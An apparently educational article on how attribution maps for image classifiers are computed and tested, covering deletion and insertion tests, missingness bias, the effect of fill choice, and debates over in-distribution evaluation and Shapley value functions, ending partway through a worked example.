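# Testing explanations of image classifiers on in-distribution inputs

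## What attribution maps are and how they are usually tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled photographs. Because no one writes the rule the network uses to choose a label, people can't look it up, and they can't simply read it from the weights. An attribution map tries to recover part of that rule for one picture. It scores each pixel or patch by how much it contributed to the network's output, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in a network, and specialists may use them to decide whether to trust one. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017)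 computed maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggested that doctors could consult them on borderline grades.

A doctor who uses an attribution map needs to know whether it is right. The usual test deletes the map's highest-scoring pixels and records how far the network's output falls. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. In-distribution tests try to measure how much the output depends on those pixels while keeping the altered images within the range of the training data.

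### Scores, probabilities and training data

To a network, an image is an array of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Write $x$ for the array and $x_i$ for one of its entries. The network computes a raw score for every class, the logit, which can be any real number; $f_c(x)$ stands for the logit of class $c$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

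$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

A test's result can depend on whether it measures the logit or the probability of a class. Suppose a network with three classes gives logits of 5, 3 and 1, so that the first class has a probability of 0.87. If covering part of the picture lowers the second logit to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of the first class rises to 0.96 even though its logit is still 5. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to generate pictures that maximise a class score. They also used logits for their attribution maps.

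Most work on testing attribution maps uses ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. Two standard networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, appear often. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and stacks the results in layers of feature maps. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) examined off-the-shelf versions of both, which label about 76% and 81% of ImageNet's evaluation images correctly, respectively.

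A network's training photographs are treated as samples from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Some images are likely under this distribution (a dog on a lawn) and others are nearly impossible (a dog with nine grey squares covering parts of it). An image is in-distribution for a network if it comes from that network's training distribution, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The term is relative to the network, so the dog with grey squares would be in-distribution if half the training photographs had such squares. Training shapes the network's output on the kinds of images in the training set but leaves its output on other kinds unconstrained.

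### How the main methods compute a map

Every attribution method takes a network, an image and a class, so one photograph can have a different map for each class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a picture of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" highlights the white animals, and the map for "cow" highlights the black one.

The oldest approach uses the gradient, $|\partial f_c/\partial x_i|$, the rate at which the logit changes as one pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, $f_c(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$, in which the size of each weight $w_i$ reasonably measures the pixel's importance, and then treated the real network as roughly linear near the image. The approximation fails when the network saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU,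 a standard function in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the map assigns no importance to the function's only input.

Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, $x_i\,\partial f_c/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product is exactly the amount the pixel adds to the score. But *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black has the value 0, no pixel of a black ball on a white background can receive a nonzero attribution.

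Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along the way from an "empty" reference image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturating example, with the reference at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores always add up to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough to approximate the average gradient. The scores depend on the choice of reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1,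 1), where each input gets one half if the reference is (0, 0), but the second input gets everything if the reference is (1, 0). Both results are correct, but they explain the change from different references. A black reference also brings back the black ball problem, because $x_i-x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel.

Gradients can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of an image, each with different random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging also works with other gradient methods.

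Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the gradient is calculated. The ordinary calculation passes a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, and each ReLU blocks the signal wherever its forward input was negative. The guided rule also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. The resulting maps are crisp, but they are not gradients of the network's output.

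Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score itself backwards and keeps the total constant from layer to layer. If $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to unit $j$ in the next layer, then $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ is what $i$ sends to $j$, and the simplest rule returns the relevance $R_j$ in the same proportions:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

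A small constant in the denominator prevents division by something close to zero, at the price of exact conservation.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$. The attribution map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k)$, enlarged to the size of the image. It shows regions but no fine detail, because the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 outputs only a 7 by 7 grid for an image of the usual size.

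Other methods never look inside the network. Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a blank patch over the image and scores each position by the drop in output, $f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\text{patch covered}})$. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with thousands of random masks (8,000 for ResNet-50) and scores a pixel by the average class probability over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible:

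$$S_i\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_c(x\odot M_n)\,M_{n,i}$$

Here $M_n$ is a mask with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel.

These scores mean different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, Integrated Gradients divides up a difference from a reference image, and RISE averages over damaged pictures. Unsurprisingly, the maps disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

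### Looking right and being right

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network does, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Much of the early evidence for attribution methods concerned plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they inspected 200 images to see whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. The pointing game quantifies the same idea by counting how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object.

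Agreement with the box would show faithfulness only if the network relied on the object, which is uncertain. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. The network may well have learned to associate roads with cars, in which case a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower for it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, also point out that a map covering the whole of a handwritten 3 does not explain why the network chose 3 over 8. The useful evidence includes the gaps on the left, where an 8 would have ink.

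Smilkov and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, though it often failed on uniform backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues later replaced a network's weights with random numbers and got maps that looked much the same, which means the maps reveal little about the network despite their sharpness. Sarpong and Commey rank this result among the strongest criticisms of the method.

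The object's outline is therefore the wrong reference for checking a map, and no correct one exists, because people who knew which pixels the network relied on wouldn't need the map. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labels "soup bowl". SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have relied on either set of regions. When a map looks odd, the fault may lie with the method or with the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the two.

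Sundararajan and colleagues responded by arguing from axioms, properties such as completeness that any good method should have. These axioms rule out some methods but do not single out one. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. A rival method that satisfies the same axioms averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched on, and it gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference between the two is somewhat subjective. They claimed that Integrated Gradients is unique within a narrower class of methods, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Axioms also concern the formula, whereas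 a user wants to know about a particular map on a particular network, which requires an experiment.

### The deletion and insertion tests

The standard experiment is the deletion test. It runs as follows.

1. Compute the map for the class that the network predicts, and rank the pixels or patches by score.
2. Record the network's output for that class on the intact image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value, such as black, the mean colour, blur or random noise, and record the output again.
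4. Go on down the ranking, leaving the earlier pixels deleted, until the whole image or a fixed share of it is gone.
5. Plot the output against the fraction deleted and compute the area under the curve.

In most-relevant-first order, the test starts from the top of the map's ranking. If the map is faithful, the output should drop sharply early on, and the area under the output curve should be small. In least-relevant-first order, the test starts from the bottom, so the output should stay high for a long time and the area should be large. Each order mostly checks the end of the ranking it starts from, so a map can do well on one and badly on the other.

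Samek and colleagues introduced the test for colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They scored each method by the area over the curve, which is the average drop from the starting output, so a larger score is better. As a control, they also used a random ranking that ignores the network. LRP did best on all three collections and the plain gradient did worst. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the gradient scored below the random control. The classifier used there was trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues attribute the result to that mismatch.

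Petsiuk and colleagues continued the deletion until the whole image was black, and added the insertion test, which starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a larger area is better. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion, and it also had the best insertion area, 0.727. That result deserves some caution because RISE builds its maps by darkening pixels to zero, the same operation the deletion test uses to score them. In both papers, the winning method and the test also share at least one author.

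The insertion and deletion tests are less independent than they look. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that restoring the top $k$ pixels to an empty image gives the same picture as deleting all the others from the full one. If both tests use the same fill value and run to the end, insertion in most-relevant-first order produces the same images as deletion in least-relevant-first order, but in reverse. The two tests of Petsiuk and colleagues therefore differ only in the order in which pixels are deleted and in the fill, which is black in one and blur in the other.

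This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A photograph of a goldfish is cut into five equal patches, a map is used to rank them, and the probability of "goldfish" is recorded as the patches are removed. The last row is an average over many random orders.

| Fraction deleted | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
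| Least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Random control | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The area comes from joining the points with straight lines. For the first row it is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.26, where 0.45 is half the first value and 0 is half the last. The map beats the random control in both directions, by 0.19 and 0.21. The second row is the insertion curve when read from right to left. The top patch alone brings the probability to 0.40, and the top two bring it to 0.70.

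These tests assume that replacing a region with the fill value affects the network only by removing evidence. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised the concern that the score might drop simply because the network was never trained on such pictures. In the example, suppose the top patch holds the goldfish's head. The fall from 0.90 to 0.50 supports the map only if a black square over the head has the same effect on the network as having no information about the head.

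## How deleting pixels misleads the usual test

A convolutional network has no input that stands for "nothing here". It needs a full rectangle of numbers, so anyone who deletes the goldfish's head has to put something else in its place. A black square has straight edges, sharp corners and a uniform interior, and the network's filters respond to these just as they respond to scales or water. The drop in output therefore has two parts. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the photograph with one region filled in, and $f^*$ for the output the network would give if it merely lacked information about that region:

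$$f(x)-f(\tilde{x})=\underbrace{\big[f(x)-f^*\big]}_{\text{lost evidence}}+\underbrace{\big[f^*-f(\tilde{x})\big]}_{\text{effect of the fill}}$$

The deletion test measures the left side and uses it as if it were the first bracket. The second bracket can be positive or negative, because the values that replace the deleted pixels may lower the output or keep it high. We cannot read $f^*$ off an ordinary network, so the two brackets are unknown and one measurement cannot determine them.

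### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the fill used for deleted pixels can change a network's predictions. They divided 10,000 ImageNet evaluation images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and showed them to a ResNet-50 with more and more patches blacked out. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were covered. The "crossword puzzle" label fits the mask better than the flatworm, since scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword.

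The same thing happened across the whole collection. On intact images, the network's labels were spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes. When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of every image, the labels became concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They named the effect missingness bias. Once a quarter of an image was black, a changed label usually bore little relation to the original. Labels also changed quickly when the blacking out started with the patches ranked least important. This last result is weaker evidence because, unlike the concentration of labels in a few classes, it depends on an attribution map, which may have been wrong about which patches were unimportant.

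Filling the deleted pixels with the data set's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel did little to reduce the bias. Blur reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what the fully blurred pictures showed, so blur leaves some of the evidence in place. Deleting patches of up to 56 by 56 pixels still produced the bias, though more weakly at the largest sizes.

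Vision transformers allow patches of an image to be deleted without filling them with other pixels. A transformer such as ViT-B/16 turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted a patch by dropping its token after this first step. The other tokens keep their positions. ViT-S, a smaller model of the same family, mostly kept its original label even with large parts of the image missing, and its labels stayed evenly spread over the classes. When a label did change, it usually changed to a related one, such as from flatworm to sea slug.

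Some of this advantage comes from the architecture, because blacking out patches also harmed ViT-S less than the ResNet-50. Dropping tokens harmed ViT-S even less. Missing tokens seem to disturb a transformer only slightly, although an incomplete set may also be out-of-distribution for a network that always received the full set in training. Jain and colleagues trained second versions of both networks with half of the patches missing. This changed the ResNet-50's behaviour on incomplete images a great deal but hardly changed the transformer's.

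They then looked at what the bias does to a test of attribution maps. The maps came from LIME, a method that makes many copies of an image with random regions switched off and fits a linear model that predicts the logit from the regions that remain. Jain and colleagues deleted the top-scored patches and counted how many images kept their label. For each network they compared four rankings:

- the network's own LIME map
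- the map of a second network with the same architecture but a different random start
- the map of the other architecture
- a random control

On the ResNet-50, all four changed the label at about the same rate. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the network's own map changed the most labels and its sibling's came second, while the ResNet-50's map and the random control changed few.

The ResNet-50 result has two possible causes, because LIME itself works by masking. The test may be unable to detect a good map, or LIME may have produced bad ones. There is also evidence for the second cause. When Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the maps agreed with each other barely more than random maps would.

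### Checking whether altered images are out-of-distribution

A tester can check for this fault by comparing the network's internal representations of altered and normal images. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, did this for a ResNet-50 on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. They ran the deletion and insertion tests on 100 images and recorded the network's internal representation at each stage. They then plotted these representations with those of 500 normal test images using UMAP, a technique that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar items close together. With 40% of the pixels masked, the images already lay well away from the normal ones. They eventually converged on a single point, because every image ends up plain black. Blurred images also moved away,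 but less far. UMAP distorts distances, so the plot shows the direction of the shift more reliably than its size.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how far each altered image was from the nearest normal image in the network's own representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score built up on images far from the training distribution. The deletion score built up mostly in the early steps, while the images were still fairly close to it. This is a reason to distrust insertion in particular, although it looks like the more stable test. Picard and colleagues suggest that it looks stable because every run starts from an image far from the training distribution, and the methods that score well are those that move the network away from that starting point in the fewest steps.

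A check that takes less computation is to give the network a picture that contains only the fill. If the fill carries no information, the logits should be nearly equal for all classes. Picard and colleagues tried this with eight fills on a ResNet-50, and for most of them the network confidently predicted a class.

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) use an anomaly detector to estimate how likely each altered image is to come from the training distribution, then multiply the class probability by that estimate. This gives less weight to confident predictions on unusual images. But it doesn't recover $f^*$, because the reduction doesn't take into account what the network would have output for a less unusual image. The detector is more useful as a warning that part of the deletion curve deserves little trust.

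### Rankings that change with the fill

If the effect of the fill were small, or equal for all maps, the choice of fill would not alter which method wins. Picard and colleagues tested this with more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images. They used eleven fills of four kinds:

- a single value: zero, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the data set
- uniform or normal noise
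- material from the image itself, such as its own mean colour or its shuffled pixels
- scrambled versions of the image's spatial frequencies

On a ResNet-50, the deletion ranking depended so heavily on the fill that the researchers consider it unreliable for comparing methods. Someone could pick a fill that makes a particular method win. The insertion ranking was much steadier, for the reason given above. On a vision transformer, deletion was just as unreliable, and insertion also became somewhat unstable. Subtracting one area from the other, a remedy proposed in earlier work, did not produce a stable ranking either.

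Part of the cause is present even in a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$, with $d$ pixels. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by exactly $w_ix_i$. The first pixel deleted stays deleted for all $d$ steps of the test, the second for $d-1$ steps, and so on, so the deletion area is smallest when pixels are deleted in decreasing order of $w_ix_i$. In a linear model, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion with a zero patch and RISE all rank pixels by $w_ix_i$, so all four are optimal when deleted pixels are set to zero. The plain gradient ranks pixels by $w_i$, which is generally not optimal.

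Picard and colleagues also state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal when the fill adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. The proof has a sign error. Such noise raises a pixel by one half on average, which changes the output by $+w_i/2$, so the area is smallest when the most negative weights go first. That is the reverse of the gradient's order. Their broader conclusion survives the correction. If the fill replaces pixel $i$ with a value $r_i$, the output falls by

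$$w_i(x_i-r_i)$$

and the best map is the one that ranks pixels by this product. In a linear model, that map is Integrated Gradients with the fill as its reference image.

The choice of fill can change which map wins, even for a model with two pixels. Let $f=2x_1+4x_2$, with $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.6$. A black fill lowers the output by 1.8 for the first pixel and 2.4 for the second, so the winning map ranks the second pixel first. A grey fill of 0.5 lowers it by 0.8 and 0.4, so the opposite map wins. Both results are valid, but the two fills measure different things about the model, and this source of disagreement would remain even if every altered image were in-distribution.

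A real network also responds to how strange the images are. Picard and colleagues measured how much each fill lowered the logits, which they take as a sign of how much information it removes, and how far it moved the images from the training distribution. The fills that lowered the logits more also moved the images further, and none of the usual fills did well on both measures. Lower logits are an imperfect sign because they, too, mix the effect of losing evidence with the effect of the fill itself. They got a better trade-off from a fill that they optimise separately for each network to bring the activity just before the network's last layer close to zero.

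Larger patches may reduce the problem. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, deleted patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 49 to an image, and scored each method by the gap between its least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first areas. These are some of their results for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50:

| Method | Black fill | Mean colour | Blur |
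|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 16.22 | 17.38 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 14.57 | 16.01 |
| Gradient | 11.52 | 11.45 | 10.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.28 | 10.51 | 10.04 |
| Input×Gradient | 8.21 | 8.48 | 7.57 |

The order is the same in every column, even with the other three methods they tested included. When they deleted single pixels instead, the gradient and Integrated Gradients got completely different scores from different fills, so patch size probably explains some of the disagreement with Picard and colleagues. Testing three fills rather than eleven may also explain some of it. The order isn't stable on every network, either. On AlexNet, an older network, RISE came fifth of the eight methods with a black fill and first with the mean colour, although the scores were close together.

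### High scores without faithful maps

When a test uses strange images, a map can score well by exploiting the network's response to them. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) searched for masks that raise the probability of a label the network had considered very unlikely for the full picture. For one picture of a bird from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. They then optimised a ranking of the picture's pixels to favour "frog". Restoring the pixels to a grey image in that order produced an insertion area of 0.71 for "frog". A ranking for "cat" on a picture of a ship reached 0.18. Every visible pixel came from the original photograph, so the apparent evidence for a frog has to lie in the selection of pixels and the shape of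 the grey area around them.

This undermines the usual inference from a high insertion area. If the bird's top pixels, shown alone, make the network answer "bird", a tester concludes that those pixels led to the answer. The same kind of demonstration is available for "frog", which was never the answer. Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic to describe the gap. A method is complete if it can justify the labels the network gives, and sound if it can't justify others. (This is a different sense of "complete" from the one used for Integrated Gradients.) With $g$ for the insertion area of a label and $p$ for its probability on the intact image, they define

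$$\text{completeness}=\min\!\left(\frac{g}{p},1\right),\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\!\left(\frac{p}{g},1\right)$$

with small thresholds so that negligible probabilities don't distort the ratios. In one photograph the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One map for "desktop computer" had an insertion area of 0.29. Its completeness was perfect, but its soundness was only 0.13/0.29, or about 0.45. A stronger penalty on ragged masks brought the area down to 0.15, close to the network's own figure.

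The ordinary insertion test checks only completeness, and only for the top label. Adding a soundness check doesn't rule out every misleading score. One published method returned the map for the top label whichever label the tester asked about, and it got a good soundness score because it never produced maps to justify the other labels.

Maps that ignore the network can also score well. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues found that a random map had a deletion area of 0.45, better than two published methods (0.48 and 0.58) and the default version of their own (0.50). A smooth blob in the middle of the picture had an insertion area of 0.74, matching their own method, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject there.

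Gupta and colleagues nevertheless think that image classifiers mostly work well on masked inputs. That is hard to reconcile with the crossword and maze predictions that Jain and colleagues saw. Still, the frog example came from a deliberate search, which Grad-CAM does not do. The risk is greatest for methods that tune a mask against the same output the test measures.

Wang and Wang extended that approach by optimising the deletion order itself. The test uses only a map's ranking of the patches, so the highest-scoring map is the one that gives the highest-scoring order. Finding that order exactly is computationally intractable, but a greedy search gets close by deleting, at each step, the patch whose removal lowers the output most. Simulated annealing gets closer by swapping pairs of patches thousands of times, keeping the swaps that improve the score and, early on, some that don't. On ResNet-18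 with a black fill, the optimised order scored 31.69, almost twice the 16.24 of Grad-CAM, the highest-scoring existing method.

Wang and Wang call the optimised order the principled explanation for the deletion test, but their own cross-check gives a reason to doubt that it explains the network. When they optimised an order for the most-relevant-first test alone and then reversed it, deleting the patches ranked least relevant first, the prediction also collapsed quickly. An order optimised for least-relevant-first did well in both directions. The likely reason is that a most-relevant-first search looks for small changes that wreck the output, and moving the image out of distribution can do that. The optimised maps also became noisier with smaller patches. Wang and Wang therefore recommend large patches, and either the least-relevant-first order or the gap between the two orders.

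### A plant-disease classifier that random deletion fooled faster

The fault also appears in applied work. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. The network labels 99.52% of their test images correctly. They tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images, and a random control on 50.

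| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random control | 0.225 | 0.902 |

On the usual reading of the deletion scores, both maps are worse than no map. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the images rather than the maps. A leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so deleting a compact region can leave most of the useful texture in place. They give more weight to insertion, where both maps beat the control, but the margins are only 0.03 and 0.02, and the control used a quarter as many images.

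Their explanation works only if the evidence is also redundant, so that any intact stretch of diseased leaf is enough for the right label. Random deletion would then be faster because scattered holes damage all such stretches at once, while a compact hole leaves some intact. If the evidence were instead spread evenly and simply added up, every deletion order would remove it at about the same rate and the curves would roughly coincide. Redundant evidence is quite possible for a disease that covers a leaf.

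The out-of-distribution reading is based on the shape of the holes. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a smooth region, so deleting them leaves the rest of the leaf looking natural, while deleting pixels in random order breaks up the whole picture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains a similar case this way, suggesting that random removal may have added patterns that changed the network's answer more than orderly removal did. Wang and Wang found more direct evidence in ResNet-18. When they randomly deleted equal amounts of an image in patches of different sizes, the output fell faster with smaller patches. Yet deleting the smallest patches should have removed the least information, because single missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours.

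The plant-disease network also performs poorly on speckled images. In a separate robustness test, strong random noise reduced its accuracy to 20%, while its accuracy stayed above 90% under all but the strongest blur.

The random control's two areas also suggest that the fill affects the result. Insertion is deletion in reverse, so a random order should get about the same area in both tests if the fill and step size are the same. Mandal and colleagues describe a blurred fill for both, but the control's area was 0.225 in one and 0.902 in the other. The two tests must have altered the images differently, perhaps with black in one and blur in the other, as Petsiuk and colleagues did. That difference changed the area by 0.68 for a ranking that contains no information about the network. This isn't conclusive, because a mild blur leaves evidence in the picture that black would remove.

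Mandal and colleagues attribute the advantage of random deletion to the lost evidence, while the rival reading attributes it to the effect of the fill. These are the two brackets at the start of this section, and the test measures only their sum. Comparing a map with a random control would cancel the effect of the fill if that effect were equal for scattered and compact holes, but the two readings differ on whether it is. A control that cuts compact holes at random positions would be fairer to Grad-CAM, but it would not decide between the readings, since both predict that compact holes do less damage. Deciding between them requires an estimate of $f^*$, which in turn requires a network for which images with missing regions are in-distribution.

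## What an in-distribution test must satisfy, and the case against requiring one

The usual argument for in-distribution testing comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argue there that a deletion test can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of the shift in distribution. To see how large the shift can be, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet image with the mean colour. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5% on these. New ResNet-50s trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

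The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to predict most of the labels, but the ordinary network failed to use it. Missing information alone can't explain that network's fall to 0.5% accuracy. However, the retrained networks may have reached 63.53% by using cues that the ordinary one never relied on, so the gap between the two accuracies does not measure how much of the ordinary network's fall came from losing the cues it did rely on.

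### The objection that one network leaves nothing in doubt

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. They work on text classifiers, but their point is general. For a single trained network, the cause of a drop is unambiguous: replacing some features changed the output. The output might have been different if the altered input had been in-distribution, but that would take a different training set, and so a different network.

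This objection applies to $f^*$, the output a network would give if it merely lacked information about a region. For an ordinary network, $f^*$ is undefined until someone specifies what lacking information means.

Hase and colleagues still reject out-of-distribution inputs, for another reason. They hold that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data about which features count for or against a label. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights and the designers' choice of architecture and training settings (the model's prior). Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they reflect something other than what people expect.

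Their example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, a tester replaces the word with the MASK token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and records the change in the model's output. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for MASK alone, and no training example determines what that output should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "dreadful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. The word's score is 0.48 if one random seed produces 0.50 for MASK, but 0.03 if another produces 0.95, although both models learned the same thing about "dreadful".

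This is a better argument than the one about ambiguous causes, because it applies to a single fixed network. But it depends on a claim about people's expectations, which Hase and colleagues make without surveying anyone. The two kinds of input also differ only in degree, since seeds affect outputs on ordinary inputs too. Hase and colleagues concede that their remedy, training on inputs with random deletions, may not remove the seed's influence entirely.

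### What realistic inputs cannot reveal

One argument against requiring in-distribution inputs is that a network is a function on every possible array of pixel values, so its output on a half-blackened photograph is also part of its behavior. Software testers routinely learn how a program works by giving it inputs that no user would type.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the argument in causal terms. They distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the numbers the program receives as input. Two properties may always occur together in the world, but the numbers are separate inputs, so anyone can change one without changing the other. The effect of that change on the output is the number's influence, and measuring it requires no theory of why the properties occur together.

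Realistic inputs can also fail to distinguish two networks. If every boat in a collection is on water and no other picture contains water, a network that detects hulls and one that detects water will give the same answer for every picture. A test restricted to such pictures must treat the two networks alike, whatever formula it uses. The water detector will fail on a photograph of a boat on a trailer, and an engineer who wants to discover that failure in advance has to use a picture from outside the distribution.

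### On-distribution and off-distribution Shapley values

The same dispute has a precise form in the literature on Shapley values. A Shapley value switches the features of an input on one at a time, records how much each adds to the output, and averages over every possible order. This requires a value function $v(S)$, the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. There are two main candidates. The on-distribution version averages the network's output over realistic inputs that agree with the known features:

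$$v_{\text{on}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The off-distribution version keeps the known features and draws the others from the data without regard to them:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $X$ is a random input from the data and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. Researchers call the two versions conditional (or observational) and interventional (or marginal). The on-distribution version also gives one possible definition of $f^*$ for a fixed network, because it uses only the network's outputs on realistic inputs.

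Janzing and colleagues compare the two on a small example. Two features are each 0 or 1, they are always equal, and both values are equally common. The network uses only the first, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | On-distribution | Off-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

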